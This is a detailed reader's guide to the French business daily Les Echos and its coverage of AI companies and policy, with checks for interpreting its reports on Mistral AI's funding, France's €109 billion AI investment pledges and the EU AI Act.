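# Les Echos and its coverage of AI companies and policy

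## What Les Echos is and how to find its AI reporting

Les Echos is France's leading business daily, a Paris newspaper that covers companies, markets, economic policy and technology. The brothers Robert and Émile Servan-Schreiber founded it in 1908 as Les Echos de l'Exportation, a four-page monthly. LVMH's profile of the paper, *Les Echos*, says it originally served to promote the family's business, which exported hardware and haberdashery. It became a daily in 1928. Pearson, a British media group, bought it in 1988 and sold it in 2007 to the luxury group LVMH, whose head, Bernard Arnault, has since clashed with the paper's journalists over their independence.

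Jacques Barraux, a former managing editor of Les Echos, told readers that the paper's orientation was "essentially economic liberal", meaning that it prefers the market to state planning and regards private enterprise as the most effective tool, if not the only one. "Liberal" here has its French sense of pro-market, not its left-leaning American sense.

Les Echos has 220 journalists and up to 30 million monthly visitors, and it gets 60 percent of its revenue from digital sources, according to Henriksson's *AI as an engagement driver* (2025), an article for the news publishers' association WAN-IFRA. The 30 million probably counts visits rather than separate people, because Henriksson credits Le Parisien, a general-interest daily in the same group with a much wider public, with only 20 million readers a month. LVMH's profile still lists about 4.1 million unique visitors and an editorial staff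 of 240, but those numbers are more than ten years old.

Les Echos lost €4 million in 2025, according to La Lettre's *Le quotidien Les Échos reste dans le rouge en 2025* (2026). In mid-2026 the Les Echos-Le Parisien group announced about sixty job cuts. These are outside the newsrooms, mostly in sales, advertising and IT, according to Journal du Net's *Le groupe Les Echos-Le Parisien annonce la suppression d'une soixantaine de postes* (2026), so the plan should not in itself reduce the reporting.

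Christophe Jakubyszyn was the newsroom's director as of 28 September 2026 (Paquette, 2026, *Les Échos s'organisent après la plainte de Sébastien Lecornu sur la fuite*). Some outdated online reference entries still list François Vidal, who took over in March 2023. Jakubyszyn spent more than a decade at Le Monde and became vice-president of its journalists' society in 2003, according to his speaker's biography (Les Rencontres Économiques, *Christophe Jakubyszyn*).

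### Where AI stories run

Tech-Médias, the section on technology, telecoms and media companies, has a subsection for artificial intelligence and is the obvious place to start, but searching the whole site is safer because many AI reports run elsewhere. Ministère de l'Économie's *Intelligence artificielle en entreprise* (2026), a weekly press review on AI at work compiled by librarians at the French economy ministry, lists Les Echos reports from three consecutive days in its issue of 13 May 2026. Their web addresses place them in three different parts of the site. Joséphine Boone's report on the growing and unpredictable cost of AI for companies ran in Tech-Médias. Tifenn Clinkemaillié's report on an AI platform from the French company OIB Solutions that sells insurance policies without human intervention ran under banking and insurance. Neïla Beyler's report on the consulting firm McKinsey,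 which is starting to use AI to decide which consultant goes to which client, ran in a section on working life. Because the review covers AI at work, this sample overstates how much of the paper's AI coverage is about the workplace.

Coverage of the subjects that bring most foreign readers to the paper is also spread across sections. Mistral AI is a Paris startup that develops large language models, the technology behind chatbots. It dates from 28 April 2023, as one of its founders told the Assemblée nationale, the lower house of the French parliament. News about it may appear in the startup pages as well as in Tech-Médias. The AI Action Summit, an international meeting that France hosted in Paris in February 2025 with India as co-chair, was a presidential event, so it concerns the political desk as much as the technology reporters. The AI Act, the European Union's 2024 law on artificial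 intelligence, applies in stages, and the Brussels correspondents cover much of it. The opinion pages carry arguments about all three subjects.

According to 24 ORE System's *Les Echos*, an undated page from an Italian firm that sells advertising space, the print edition puts economic news from France and abroad in its first section and company news in its second. The paper also publishes 110 themed dossiers a year on subjects such as high-tech and innovation, so an AI story that isn't in the news pages may be in one of those.

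Joséphine Boone is the first reporter to follow. She covers AI for Tech-Médias and co-presents the paper's AI podcast with Marina Alcaraz and Samir Touzani. In the ministry's examples, Clinkemaillié and Beyler approach AI through insurance and working life. Searches for older articles will turn up Benoît Georges, who launched the paper's first dedicated AI coverage in March 2018. He then spent five years in New York as a freelancer, and now writes newsletters and manages AI projects at the paper, according to WAN-IFRA's *Benoît Georges*.

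The podcast is "Les Echos de l'IA". Each week a presenter interviews someone about how AI is changing their profession, in under ten minutes, according to the programme's own description in Podnews' *Les Echos de l'IA*. It is free on the usual platforms, which makes it the easiest way into the paper's AI coverage for anyone who understands French and has no subscription. However, two of the episodes in Anghami's *Bénédicte de Raphélis Soissan (Clustree)*, a page on a music and podcast service, feature company founders with a business to promote. Boone interviews Pascal Lorne, co-founder and chief executive of GoJob, about matching candidates with employers, and Touzani interviews Grégoire Pigné, a cancer doctor who co-founded the company Pulse Life, about AI as a medical assistant. Both men know their field, but ten minutes leaves little room for a second opinion, so an episode is weak evidence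 that a product works, even if it accurately records what the founder claims.

### News, opinion and paid content

Boone's article of 12 May 2026 is a typical news report. Its headline opens with the quotation « Les développeurs deviennent des machines à consommer du token » ("developers are becoming machines for consuming tokens"). Tokens are the fragments of text by which AI companies bill their customers, and the article explains why the monthly bill has become hard to predict. The opinion in the headline is that of the person Boone quotes.

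Guest pieces can also have quotation marks in their headlines, however, so the marks don't show what type of article it is. The full headline of Pavie (2026), *Intelligence artificielle*, quotes the author himself, to the effect that humans have for the first time made a technology that acts without anyone being able to answer for what it does. Xavier Pavie's employer, the business school ESSEC, lists the piece among his articles, with an abstract that calls for a fundamental rethink of accountability in technology. Citing it as "Les Echos warns that nobody controls AI" would wrongly attribute Pavie's warning to the newspaper.

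The byline is the surest way to tell staff journalists, who are identified as such, from outside authors, who are listed with a job title or institution. The French labels also help. A "tribune" is a one-off argument by an outsider, and a "chronique" is a column by a staff member or a regular outside contributor. CNFPT's *3ème concours d'administrateur territorial* (2025), an examination paper for senior local-government officials, includes one of each on AI, neither of which represents the paper's position. The chronique, by G. Babinet (13 May 2024), argues that France should bet on AI in the service of ecology, and the tribune, by N. Gomart (4 July 2024), argues that AI cannot do without people.

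An editorial is the only type of article that justifies writing "Les Echos argues". It usually carries the word "édito" or "éditorial" and the name of a senior journalist. Media in other countries often blur the distinction between the paper's views and its gu

ests' when they quote it, and a foreign press review may attribute a guest's argument to Les Echos itself.

Sponsored content is advertising in the form of an article. French press law requires the word "publicité" or "communiqué" above it, and on news sites the word "partenaire" (partner) is another sign that a company has paid. Some content falls between advertising and journalism. The AI coverage that Georges launched in 2018 combined a web section and print supplements with a think tank of researchers and partner companies, which published its first white paper in April 2019. Such a white paper is not an advertisement, but companies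 with an interest in the subject helped produce it, so it is worth checking the list of partners before citing it as Les Echos journalism.

### What the paywall hides, and how to trace a claim

All three May 2026 reports are for subscribers only. Non-subscribers can see roughly what the ministry's librarians passed on: the headline, the journalist's name, the date and a summary of two or three sentences. That is enough to establish that Les Echos published a story and when, but seldom enough to judge the story. According to the summary of the insurance report, the OIB Solutions platform is a first in France that could upend the sector, but it is unclear whether the journalist established this or the company said so. According to the McKinsey summary, the firm has not yet informed its clients of the change. This is the most newsworthy part, but the summary doesn't identify the source. Anyone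 relying on such details has to read the full article.

A full subscription gives unlimited access to articles and 35 years of archives. In June 2026 the paper presented a cheaper offer, "La Sélection", at an introductory €9.90 a month, according to *Information fatigue* (2026), a report on the launch by The Audiencers for publishing professionals. Its subscribers get 9 to 15 of the 120 to 150 articles Les Echos produces each day, and can share five a month. The editors choose for balance and usefulness across all subjects, so the offer is poorly suited to following AI and may well leave out the article one needs. Libraries are often a better option, since many subscribe to press databases such as Europresse or Factiva that carry the paper's text. Public bodies occasionally reprint articles in full, as happened with the two opinion pieces in the examination paper.

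Much of what circulates in English about French AI companies is second-hand, with a phrase such as "according to Les Echos". The original is easier to find by searching in French for the company's name, the key figure and the journalist's name if there is one. It also helps to try different spellings, because the paper writes its name without an accent, La Lettre and other French outlets write "Les Échos", and "to Les Echos" becomes "aux Echos" in French. The web addresses of the three May reports contain the section and most of the headline, so you can find words to search for even in a dead or locked link. Each address ends in a serial number that rises with the date.

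The next step is to establish whether the claim comes from an interviewee or from Les Echos itself. If an executive "told Les Echos" something, the claim is the executive's and the paper vouches only for the quotation. Interviewees sometimes publish the whole interview themselves, so the press offices of companies and ministries are worth checking. The Banque de France (2026), for example, posted a free English version of its governor's 9 February interview on its site a week later. If Les Echos reported the matter on its own authority, its source may be unnamed. After a report on the government's plans for the 2027 budget, the prime minister, Sébastien Lecornu, referred the leak to the public prosecutor, and Jakubyszyn told his staff by email not to answer investigators' questions that could identify where it came from, as Paquette reported. Readers won't be able to identify a source protected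 in this way, but they can look for a second outlet with its own source.

That outlet should preferably not belong to LVMH, which owns Les Echos, Le Parisien and Challenges. LVMH also took over L'Opinion and L'Agefi in 2025, according to *Capital Finance, enjeu du duel Beytout* (Paquette, 2026). The titles have separate newsrooms, but several articles that repeat "according to Les Echos" count as one report, whoever owns them.

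### The paper's own AI products

Les Echos also uses AI to sell subscriptions. Its oldest AI product for readers, "Playlist de l'actu", is a text-to-speech feature introduced in October 2024. Twice a day, it turns the latest top articles into audio for premium subscribers. Henriksson reported that Violaine Degas, the paper's chief digital officer, conceded at a conference in Paris that use was modest, though many listeners use it regularly.

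A second project is an English version of the app's evening selection. Every evening between six and eight, the app highlights the 12 to 15 articles that the newsroom considers most important. Some corporate clients wanted these in English for their foreign employees, so the paper began comparing how well language models translated its old articles, and planned a release for early 2026. It is unclear whether that release took place. The Audiencers does not mention an English edition in its June 2026 account of the paper's subscription offers, and that summer's job cuts fell partly on the IT staff. If the English selection exists, it would be useful for following the news but unreliable for quotation, because French business reporting uses the conditional ("aurait levé", "would have raised") to mark a claim as unconfirmed, and a translation that drops the conditional presents a rumour as fact.

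The most ambitious product is an answer engine for businesses and professionals. Degas described it as a retrieval system built on more than 35 years of articles. Such a system searches the archive for passages relevant to the user's question and gives them to a language model, which uses them to write an answer. The paper planned to launch it in the first half of 2026 and seems to have done so. The Audiencers reported that by June the paper's offer for heavy users included "a new AI assistant" alongside the archives. The assistant and the answer engine are described as having the same purpose and audience, but nobody at the paper has explicitly said they are the same product.

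Degas expected the service to stand out for its reliability, with few hallucinations (statements that a model makes up), but gave no error rate. Retrieval reduces hallucinations because the model works from real text. The model can still merge two articles or present a company's plans from three years ago as current, which is a serious risk with AI firms whose valuations and partners change within months. Because it draws on the paper's own archive, it is also likely to repeat errors in the original reports. For research on AI companies, the assistant is mainly useful for finding articles, which the reader then has to open and check for dates.

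## How to read its reports on Mistral AI and French startups

Reports on Mistral go out of date quickly. The company raised €105 million in June 2023, two months after its founding, and €3 billion in September 2026, according to Orrick (2026), the law firm that advised it on both rounds. Between the two rounds, it began selling computing power as well as language models, and Microsoft became one of its computing customers.

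### What Les Echos has reported on Mistral

Readers without a subscription see Les Echos's reporting on Mistral mainly when other outlets credit it. The most important example is a July 2026 deal in which Microsoft agreed to use part of the computing capacity that Mistral is building in Europe, and to offer Mistral's models more widely in its own products. O'Brien and O'Reilly-Durand credit "Les Echos, Microsoft" for their summary of the deal in *La Machine #86*. *La Machine* is a newsletter from the French Tech Journal, an English-language site about French startups.

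The credit doesn't make the story an exclusive. Microsoft and Mistral (2026) announced the deal in a joint press release on 21 July, and the news agency AFP quoted their statement in a report that Deccan Chronicle published as *Microsoft Bets Big on AI, Signs Multi-Billion-Dollar Pact With Mistral* (2026). Comparing the time on Les Echos's article with the time of the release shows whether the paper had the story first. An article from the day before would mean the paper had its own source, whose account the companies then confirmed. If the article appeared in the same minute as the release, the companies usually briefed the journalist in advance, on condition that nothing appeared early.

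The announcement confirmed that the two companies had signed and that Microsoft would get access to Mistral's processors. The companies described the price only as "multibillion dollar", and in September the French Tech Journal still wrote only of "billions of dollars". Nobody can calculate the revenue per year from that without the length of the contract.

Reports on data centres need similar care, because they tend to mix capacity that exists with capacity that Mistral hopes to build. In March 2026, Mistral borrowed $830 million for computing capacity that includes a site with 13,800 Nvidia chips at Bruyères-le-Châtel, south of Paris, according to *EDF, BMW, Airbus*, an article from the French AI news site ActuIA. By August, the figure under discussion was a gigawatt, which O'Brien and O'Reilly-Durand put in the headline of *La Machine #88*. At two to three kilowatts per chip, including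 cooling, a gigawatt would run several hundred thousand chips, more than twenty times as many as at Bruyères-le-Châtel. The chips on order and the gigawatt are not the same project.

Interviews with Arthur Mensch, Mistral's co-founder and chief executive, are the best source for what the company intends but a poor one for how well it is doing. A Mensch quotation in a French newspaper may come from an interview with a foreign one, and the words "aux « Echos »" or "au « Financial Times »" beside it show which newspaper he spoke to. In September 2026, for example, he spoke to the Financial Times and CNBC, while Mistral's chief financial officer, Johan Bergqvist, spoke to Reuters, according to The French Tech Journal's *Mistral AI Raises €3 Billion at €21 Billion Valuation* (2026). That article credits none of the quotations to Les Echos.

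Mensch told CNBC that the models Mistral would release "very soon" would be "very competitive". He was right about the timing, since a new model came out on 6 October, but not necessarily about its competitiveness. Boursorama's *IA : Mistral tente de revenir dans la course avec son nouveau modèle* (2026) reported that the company hoped the model would get it back into the race against its American and Chinese rivals.

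### Four checks for company news

Readers can first check whether the article names its source or relies on an unnamed one, which French papers usually signal with "selon nos informations" (according to our information). Few people outside the company, the investors and their advisers know the terms of a funding round, and some of these insiders gain if a high valuation is published before the others have signed. A named source isn't always independent either. Orrick knows the terms of Mistral's rounds better than any journalist, but it worked for Mistral.

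Readers also need to know whether the parties have signed, and the verbs in French business reporting are a fairly reliable guide. "Discute", "négocie" and "envisage" describe talks, while "a signé" and "a bouclé" (has closed) describe a finished deal. In July 2026, TechRepublic reported in a headline collected by the technology news aggregator Toolradar that Samsung was weighing a €1 billion investment in Mistral. Samsung led the funding round in September. That confirms Samsung as an investor but doesn't confirm the €1 billion figure, which came from the talks.

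The word "partenariat" (partnership) calls for particular caution because it can mean anything from a paid contract to a joint trial. A list of famous customers also doesn't show how much they pay. In its headline, ActuIA names EDF, BMW and Airbus but adds that concrete contracts "remain sparse".

It also matters whether the money is equity, debt or payment for a service. Equity investors buy shares, which sets a value on the company, and Mistral doesn't have to repay them. A loan must be repaid with interest and sets no valuation. French articles use "lever" (to raise) for both. The March loan and the September share sale total about €3.7 billion, so a reporter can accurately write that Mistral raised that much in 2026, but roughly a fifth of it is debt. Microsoft's billions are payment for a service that Mistral must first spend heavily to provide, and Microsoft apparently put nothing into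 the September round, Bergqvist told Reuters.

Most people make mistakes on the last check, which is about revenue. A revenue figure can be booked, meaning it appears in the accounts for a completed period, or annualised, meaning someone has multiplied a recent month's revenue by twelve, or it can be a target.

Mistral's annualised revenue was $400 million in February 2026. This means it was taking in about $33 million a month, not that it had earned $400 million over the previous year. Its target for 2026 was €1 billion. By September, Mensch was instead saying that the company was on track for $1 billion in annual recurring revenue by the end of the year, and that he expected to beat that.

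Mistral's goal of $1 billion in annual recurring revenue is much easier to reach than its goal of €1 billion in revenue for 2026, though the two sound alike. The first requires a rate of about $83 million a month by December. The second requires €1 billion in revenue over the whole year, a total that can't be booked before 2027. If monthly revenue climbed steadily from $33 million in February to $83 million in December, the year would bring in about $670 million, or a little under €600 million at September's exchange rate. Mensch could then keep his September promise while Mistral missed the €1 billion by about 40 percent. An article that treats his September statement as proof that Mistral will earn €1 billion in 2026 has confused the two goals.

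### The September 2026 round from rumour to announcement

In June 2026 word spread that Mistral was seeking about €3 billion at a valuation of €20 billion. In July O'Brien and O'Reilly-Durand still wrote only that the company was "reportedly exploring" such a round. At that stage the story failed the first two checks, because no named source had confirmed it and nobody had signed a deal.

On 8 September Mistral announced that it had raised €3 billion at a "post-money" valuation of more than €21 billion. Post-money means that the valuation includes the cash that the investors have just put in. Taking €21 billion as the round figure, two sums follow:

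- 21 − 3 = 18, so the investors valued Mistral at about €18 billion before their money came in.
- 3 ÷ 21 = 0.143, so they bought about 14 percent of the company.

The new investors hold less than 14 percent of Mistral, because that figure is the share sold to everyone in the round, including existing shareholders. Tech.eu's *Mistral secures €3B Series D to push sovereign AI* (2026) lists the venture capital firm a16z, the Dutch chip-equipment maker ASML and the French public investment bank Bpifrance among the existing shareholders that took part. PSG Equity, one of the two co-leads, was also already a shareholder. If Samsung did invest the €1 billion mentioned in July, it holds just under 5 percent. A shareholder who owned 10 percent before the round and bought nothing in it now owns about 8.6 percent.

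The rumour was right about the amount raised, but it didn't specify whether the €20 billion valuation was pre-money or post-money. If it was post-money, Mistral did slightly better than expected. If it was pre-money, Mistral's valuation was about €2 billion lower than rumoured. Any follow-up in Les Echos or elsewhere that says the company beat expectations has to establish which valuation the rumour meant.

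Reports of the round, including Mealha's *Mistral AI raises record €3 billion in Samsung-led funding round* (2026) for the broadcaster Euronews and one in the French Tech Journal, also said that Mistral's valuation had nearly doubled in a year. The previous round, in September 2025, valued the company at €11.7 billion post-money, according to *Mistral AI raises €1.7B to accelerate technological progress with AI* (2025), an announcement on the website of Caisse des Dépôts, a French public financial institution. The rise from €11.7 billion to €21 billion is about 80 percent, but €3 billion of it is the new cash. Without that cash, investors valued the business at about €18 billion, a rise of 54 percent, which is large for one year but well short of double.

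The French Tech Journal's newsletter on the 2025 round has "14B valuation" in its title, presumably in dollars. Comparing that figure with the 2026 valuation of 21 billion without converting currencies would also misstate the growth.

The claim that the round was a record came from Mistral, and Mealha attributes it to the company. Orrick, Mistral's law firm, states it as fact. The French Tech Journal limits the record to privately held European technology companies. Readers of Les Echos can judge how careful an article on the round is by whether "selon l'entreprise" (according to the company) appears near the word "record".

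### Does the paper report Mistral's weaknesses?

Other outlets have questioned Mistral's ability to compete with the leading AI companies. In June 2026, *Mistral a-t-il déjà perdu ou compris où se repositionner ?*, in the French trade publication Le Monde Informatique, said that Mistral was clearly behind in language models even before Anthropic released Claude Mythos, and suggested that the company might find its market elsewhere. In August, *Qu'est-il advenu de la startup française Mistral AI ?*, on the French developers' site Developpez.com, described a company that had started as a direct rival of OpenAI and become a supplier of digital sovereignty, meaning AI that lets European customers depend less on American technology. It attributed this change to a shortage of computing power and money, while noting that Mistral's finances were growing.

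The argument continued after Mistral's September funding round. Despite its cheerful title, Electron Libre's *Mistral raises €3 billion and puts Europe back on the AI map* puts Europe and Mistral "in the third division". It cites the more than $120 billion raised by OpenAI and the more than $7 billion raised by the Chinese company DeepSeek in a single round. Mensch told the Financial Times that Mistral will now control about as much computing power as the Chinese laboratories, which he says matched the Americans at a fraction of the cost. This is a reasonable reply to the comparison with OpenAI, but less so to the one with DeepSeek, whose single round was about twice the size of Mistral's.

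Two decisions from the summer show the change of strategy more clearly than the fundraising totals. Mistral announced that its new computing capacity would be mainly for inference, which means running finished models for customers rather than training new ones. The French Tech Journal described the reaction as "a general freakout", and in its September announcement Mistral then stressed that the money would pay for frontier research. Mistral also said in August that it would sell access to GLM-5.2, a model made by the Chinese company Z.ai. Mensch defended this as giving customers a choice, with regional controls to protect their data. Offering a Chinese model is still awkward for a company that promises independence from foreign suppliers, and an article on Mistral and sovereignty is incomplete if it leaves this out.

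Les Echos has reported at least one weakness in AI products like Mistral's. In September 2025, The French Tech Journal's *Mistral AI goes Dutch with 14B valuation* credited Les Echos and Euronews with a story on a study by NewsGuard, which rates the reliability of news sources. In the study, the ten largest AI tools repeated false or misleading claims in 35 percent of tests on current events in August 2025, up from 18 percent a year earlier. The newsletter listed Mistral's chatbot, Le Chat, with ChatGPT and Perplexity among the tools that struggled to separate fact from fiction.

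This is weak evidence that Les Echos is tough on Mistral. It shares the credit with Euronews, so the mention of Le Chat may have come from Euronews. The failing was also common to the whole industry, and an outside company measured it. Reporting such a study takes less independence than having a staff journalist ask whether France's best-known AI company can still compete. Readers can check whether the full Les Echos articles on the September funding round and the October model address that question. A balanced article would compare the model's test results with those of its rivals and quote someone who has no stake in the company.

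Independent sources on Mistral are hard to find because many of those around it have more than one role. Samsung is an investor and plans to use Mistral's AI to improve its chip manufacturing. ASML, which invested €1.3 billion in 2025, is also a customer. Nvidia owns shares in Mistral and sells it chips. Praise from any of them is worth reporting, but Les Echos should mention the connection when it quotes them.

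### Other French startups

The paper's most useful recent piece on AI startups in general is a 2026 report on the gap between old and new software companies. The headline quotes someone who sees « une polarisation extrême » (an extreme polarisation), and the opening lines say that startups built entirely on AI are growing spectacularly, then introduce a drawback with « mais » (but). Serena, a French venture capital firm, lists the report on its press page. Investors usually list articles that quote them or mention companies they have backed, and a venture capital firm profits when people believe that new companies are overtaking old ones, so readers may want to check who supplied the headline quotation. They may also want to check whether the growth is in booked or annualised revenue, and how large the startups are, since one whose monthly revenue rises from €10,000 to €100,000 has grown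 tenfold but is still tiny.

The first check matters most for smaller companies, because there may be no second source. Lawyers, investors and a dozen newsrooms looked at Mistral's record, but a small company's "first", such as the one in the OIB Solutions report, may rest only on its own press release. For these companies, a paying customer who is willing to be named is better evidence than an interview with the founder.

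Other outlets also report news about French startups. Of the ten news items in the newsletter *La Machine #86*, O'Brien and O'Reilly-Durand credit Les Echos for one, the Microsoft deal. They credit the company itself and Maddyness, a French startup news site, for the news that the medical AI company Nabla had a new chief executive, and Reuters for the report that Airbus was moving sensitive applications to the French cloud provider Scaleway. One newsletter is a small sample, but it suggests that when a startup story in Les Echos has only one source, readers could check Maddyness for appointments and small funding rounds, and Reuters for contracts with large companies.

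## How to read its reports on the €109 billion pledges and the EU AI Act

President Emmanuel Macron launched France's national AI strategy in March 2018, the same month Les Echos began its dedicated AI coverage. The strategy has gone through three phases, and the Sénat, the upper house of parliament, put its cost at €2.4 billion in a 2026 report. Nine centres for AI research and training, for instance, share €360 million, according to the Ministère de la Culture. In February 2025, around the AI Action Summit in Paris, Macron announced €109 billion of planned private investment, about 45 times the cost of the whole strategy.

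### The summit in the news

Macron first gave the €109 billion figure on television on Sunday 9 February, the day before the summit opened, as Piquard reported in *IA* (2025), an article in Le Monde. Journalists therefore had an investment story before they had much to report on safety or international cooperation. The News International's *Macron beats French investment drum ahead of AI summit* compared the announcements to Choose France, the annual conference at which Macron courts foreign companies. *Des milliards pour l'IA... et rien d'autre*, from the French technology newsletter cafetech, made the same comparison. It added that debates on safety no longer attracted much interest and predicted that people would probably remember only the €109 billion.

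On Tuesday 11 February the United States and the United Kingdom refused to sign the summit's declaration on "inclusive and sustainable" AI. The Guardian called this a blow to hopes for a common approach to regulation. In *13 February 2025*, Coste (2025) excerpts the Guardian's report for students of English.

Two editions of Les Echos, which prints on weekdays, are enough for a first check of its priorities. The edition of Monday 10 February could hardly avoid leading on the €109 billion. By Wednesday 12 February the paper also had the failed declaration to cover, so the prominence it gave each story that day is a fairer test. Press databases usually give the page number of each article, which helps with the comparison. A business daily has good reason to give more space to investment than to diplomacy, but less excuse for printing Macron's total without a breakdown or interviewing one of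 the investors without asking how firm the pledge is.

Editorials need a separate count, since only they would show whether the paper itself treated the money as certain.

### What the €109 billion consists of

In his speech on 10 February, transcribed in *Déclaration de M. Emmanuel Macron, président de la République, sur l'intelligence artificielle*, Macron (2025) described the investments as private, both French and foreign, and as "confirmed". Piquard and Stargardter compiled a list for Reuters of pledges behind the total.

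| Investor | Amount | Purpose and terms |
|---|---|---|
| United Arab Emirates, including the state-backed fund MGX | €30–50 billion | A giant data-centre campus, with no completion date |
| Brookfield (Canada) | €20 billion | By 2030, for a data centre at Cambrai, data transfer, storage chips and renewable energy |
| Fluidstack (UK) | €10 billion | First phase of a supercomputer, under a memorandum of understanding with the French government |
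| Bpifrance (France) | €10 billion | By 2029, for French AI companies and the use of AI in business |
| Amazon (US) | €6 billion | Cloud infrastructure by 2031; Amazon had pledged more than €1.2 billion of it in May 2024 |
| Digital Realty (US) | Up to €6 billion | Data centres around Paris and in Marseille |
| Apollo (US) | $5 billion (about €4.8 billion) | Energy for AI |
| Iliad (France) | €3 billion | €2.5 billion of it for data centres |
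| Equinix (US) | €0.63 billion | Data centres around Paris and in Bordeaux |
| Mistral (France) | "Several billion" | Its own data centre, south of Paris |

The list adds up to about €110 billion without Mistral and with the Emirati money at its maximum, which already exceeds the €109 billion announced. Leaving out Bpifrance as well brings the total to about €100 billion. The remaining €9 billion or so could plausibly come from Mistral and other companies Macron mentioned, such as Orange and Thales. His office probably reached €109 billion in roughly this way, since Macron called the whole sum private and Bpifrance is a public bank.

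The pledges add up to €109 billion only if the United Arab Emirates invests €50 billion, the figure cafetech uses. The Emirates promised "30 to 50" billion. At €30 billion, the total falls to €89 billion, nearly a fifth less.

Another pledge rests on a memorandum of understanding, which is normally a statement of intent that either side can usually withdraw from. Amazon had announced at least €1.2 billion of its money nine months earlier, at Choose France. Subtracting these two amounts and the uncertain €20 billion from the Emirates leaves about €78 billion. That total still includes Digital Realty's pledge, which Stargardter wrote "could reach" €6 billion.

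The Amazon pledge also creates a risk of double counting. France Diplomatie (2025) lists 178 Choose France announcements since 2018, worth a total of €46.9 billion. An article that adds this total to the €109 billion to show how much Macron has attracted since 2018 probably counts some of Amazon's money twice.

The foreign pledges in the table come to more than €97 billion, about nine-tenths of the total, although Macron pointed out on television that not all the investors were from abroad. This foreign share makes it difficult to present the plan as one for digital sovereignty, as ministers often do. *Data centers en France* (Kloetzli, 2026), an article for the environmental news site Bon Pote, cites a parliamentary inquiry's similar finding that non-European companies account for over 90 percent of the electrical power reserved for French data-centre projects. Much of the money will also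 leave France, because the most expensive equipment in an AI data centre is its chips, which come mainly from the American company Nvidia.

### The comparison with Stargate

Macron said the €109 billion was France's equivalent of Stargate, the $500 billion data-centre plan that OpenAI, SoftBank, Oracle and MGX had announced in January 2025. His arithmetic is correct, since Stargate was worth about €485 billion, or roughly €1,400 for each American, and the French pledges came to about €1,600 per inhabitant. Relative to the size of each economy, the French figure is about twice as large.

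But the two figures measure different things. Stargate was one project by a handful of partners, while the €109 billion is the total of all the pledges Macron's office could collect for the whole country, including those for cloud infrastructure and power generation. A fair American equivalent would include the separate plans of Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft, and would be several times larger than Stargate alone. The French pledges also have different end dates, from 2026 to 2031, and some have none, so dividing the total by a number of years gives a meaningless annual figure. Neither sum had been spent. An article in Les Echos that repeats the comparison should at least attribute it to Macron.

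### What investors have built or financed since

The most optimistic figure comes from La Tribune, another French business newspaper, which reported that the government had secured nearly €90 billion of the €109 billion ten months after the summit. *Follow the money* (Lahaye, 2026), written for the Observatoire des multinationales, a group that scrutinises large companies, cites this count. "Secured" can mean anything from choosing a site to signing a loan, and it doesn't mean that anyone has spent the money. Readers also need to know whether the count includes the Emirates' pledge at €30 billion or €50 billion.

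The Emirati campus at Fouju, south-east of Paris, shows how far one large pledge had got. Petitjean (2026), in *MGX, the shady Emirati fund behind France's flagship “sovereign” data center project*, traced its ownership through the French company register. The company, Campus IA, dates from April 2025. MGX was its only shareholder in June, and Bpifrance, Nvidia and Mistral joined in December. After another capital increase in March 2026, MGX held 70 percent, Bpifrance 25, Nvidia 4 and Mistral 1. At public meetings in Fouju, the developers refused to discuss the shareholding, which they called a trade secret. Petitjean writes for the same critical group as Lahaye and is openly hostile to the project, but readers can check the shareholdings in the register.

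Environmental groups have since brought six legal challenges against the campus, according to Le Fil IA's *L'Institut Paris Région prévient que la puissance des data centers franciliens pourrait* (2026), an AI-written summary of a Le Monde article from 30 November. Nearly two years after the announcement, the project has a company with four shareholders, but whether that company may build is in dispute. Mistral owns one percent of the project, so a headline calling it "Mistral's Fouju data centre" would be misleading.

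The planned Fouju campus could eventually reach 1.4 gigawatts, about twice the capacity of all France's data centres at the end of 2024. The Institut Veblen, a think tank on ecological economics, puts that national total at about 714 megawatts. Lahaye gives 714 megawatts as the capacity added in 2024 alone, an increase of 21 percent. That can't be right, because it would put the national total at about 4,100 megawatts, far above the 2,300 that the Institut Veblen gives as the target for 2030.

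*Etude d'impact économique, social et environnemental de la filière des datacenters* (2025), an industry study by the consultancy EY, assumes that 400 of the 1,000 megawatts planned for Brookfield's Cambrai site will be running by 2030. Brookfield promised to invest all €20 billion by that year, though not all of it at Cambrai. Fluidstack's pledge is the easiest to check, since the company said its supercomputer would be operational by 2026. Mistral borrowed money in March 2026 for a site in the same department as the data centre it announced at the summit.

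Newer pledges have begun to obscure the old ones. *Data centers* (Montor, 2026), published by the business site Les News Eco, reported that the Japanese investor SoftBank announced €75 billion for France on 1 June 2026. Any later article on "investment in French AI" has to make clear whether its total includes this sum.

Montor also cites the research firm Trendeo for €67 billion of data-centre investment in 2025, which would create only 2,800 jobs, or one for about every €24 million. The industry promises 50,000 direct jobs by 2030. The Institut Veblen uses the same €67 billion in a sentence about foreign investment of all kinds, more than half of which went to data centres, and it is unclear whether the figure is the total or the data-centre share. Because of such ambiguities, when Les Echos reports a number like this, the source it gives matters more than the number itself.

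### How much attention Les Echos gives the EU

Les Echos covers the European Union more than most French newspapers do, which is a good reason to consult it on the AI Act. In *Twenty years of press articles on the European Union*, a Banque de France study, Jehle and Le Gallo (2026) examined around 100 French newspapers and magazines from January 2005 to June 2023. They searched for the word "European" and related terms, then used a language model to pick out the nearly 400,000 articles mainly about the EU. These made up less than 1 percent of everything published in an average month. The national dailies averaged over 3 percent. The share was growing at Les Echos and Le Monde, where it had passed 5 percent by mid-2023, and falling at other dailies.

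If 5 percent of the 120 to 150 articles Les Echos now produces each day were about the EU, that would be six or seven a day. However, the study ends before the hardest bargaining over the AI Act, and it counts articles on every European subject, from farming to elections. A business daily also publishes less sport and crime than its rivals, which raises the share of everything else. Tone across the press was slightly more often negative than positive, but the published results include no separate figure for Les Echos.

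### The AI Act from 2023 to 2026

In November 2023, France, Germany and Italy opposed binding rules for general-purpose models such as Mistral's. They wanted companies to follow codes of conduct instead. The final compromise kept binding rules, with lighter ones for most open-source models.

Mistral lobbied for the French position, and one of its lobbyists, Cédric O, had recently been a minister. O advised Macron on the digital economy and then served as junior minister for digital affairs until May 2022. He became a co-founder and shareholder of Mistral in April 2023 and advised it on public affairs until February 2024, according to the chair of an Assemblée nationale inquiry at which he testified. Articles from those months may describe him as a former minister, a Mistral adviser or both. An article that quotes him on the AI Act and mentions only his time as minister omits his financial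 interest in Mistral.

Later events also weakened Mistral's arguments. The company had presented itself as a European champion of open-source AI that strict rules would hurt. It then signed a first partnership with Microsoft, well before the 2026 deal, and released a proprietary model. In *Mistral AI in Microsoft’s Orbit*, an analysis for the research institute IRIS, Bourgeot describes the political criticism that followed, though he also thinks Mistral's technical success with limited resources showed that Europe could catch up. The articles from the negotiations predate that first partnership, so an archive search needs to extend past December 2023 to cover it.

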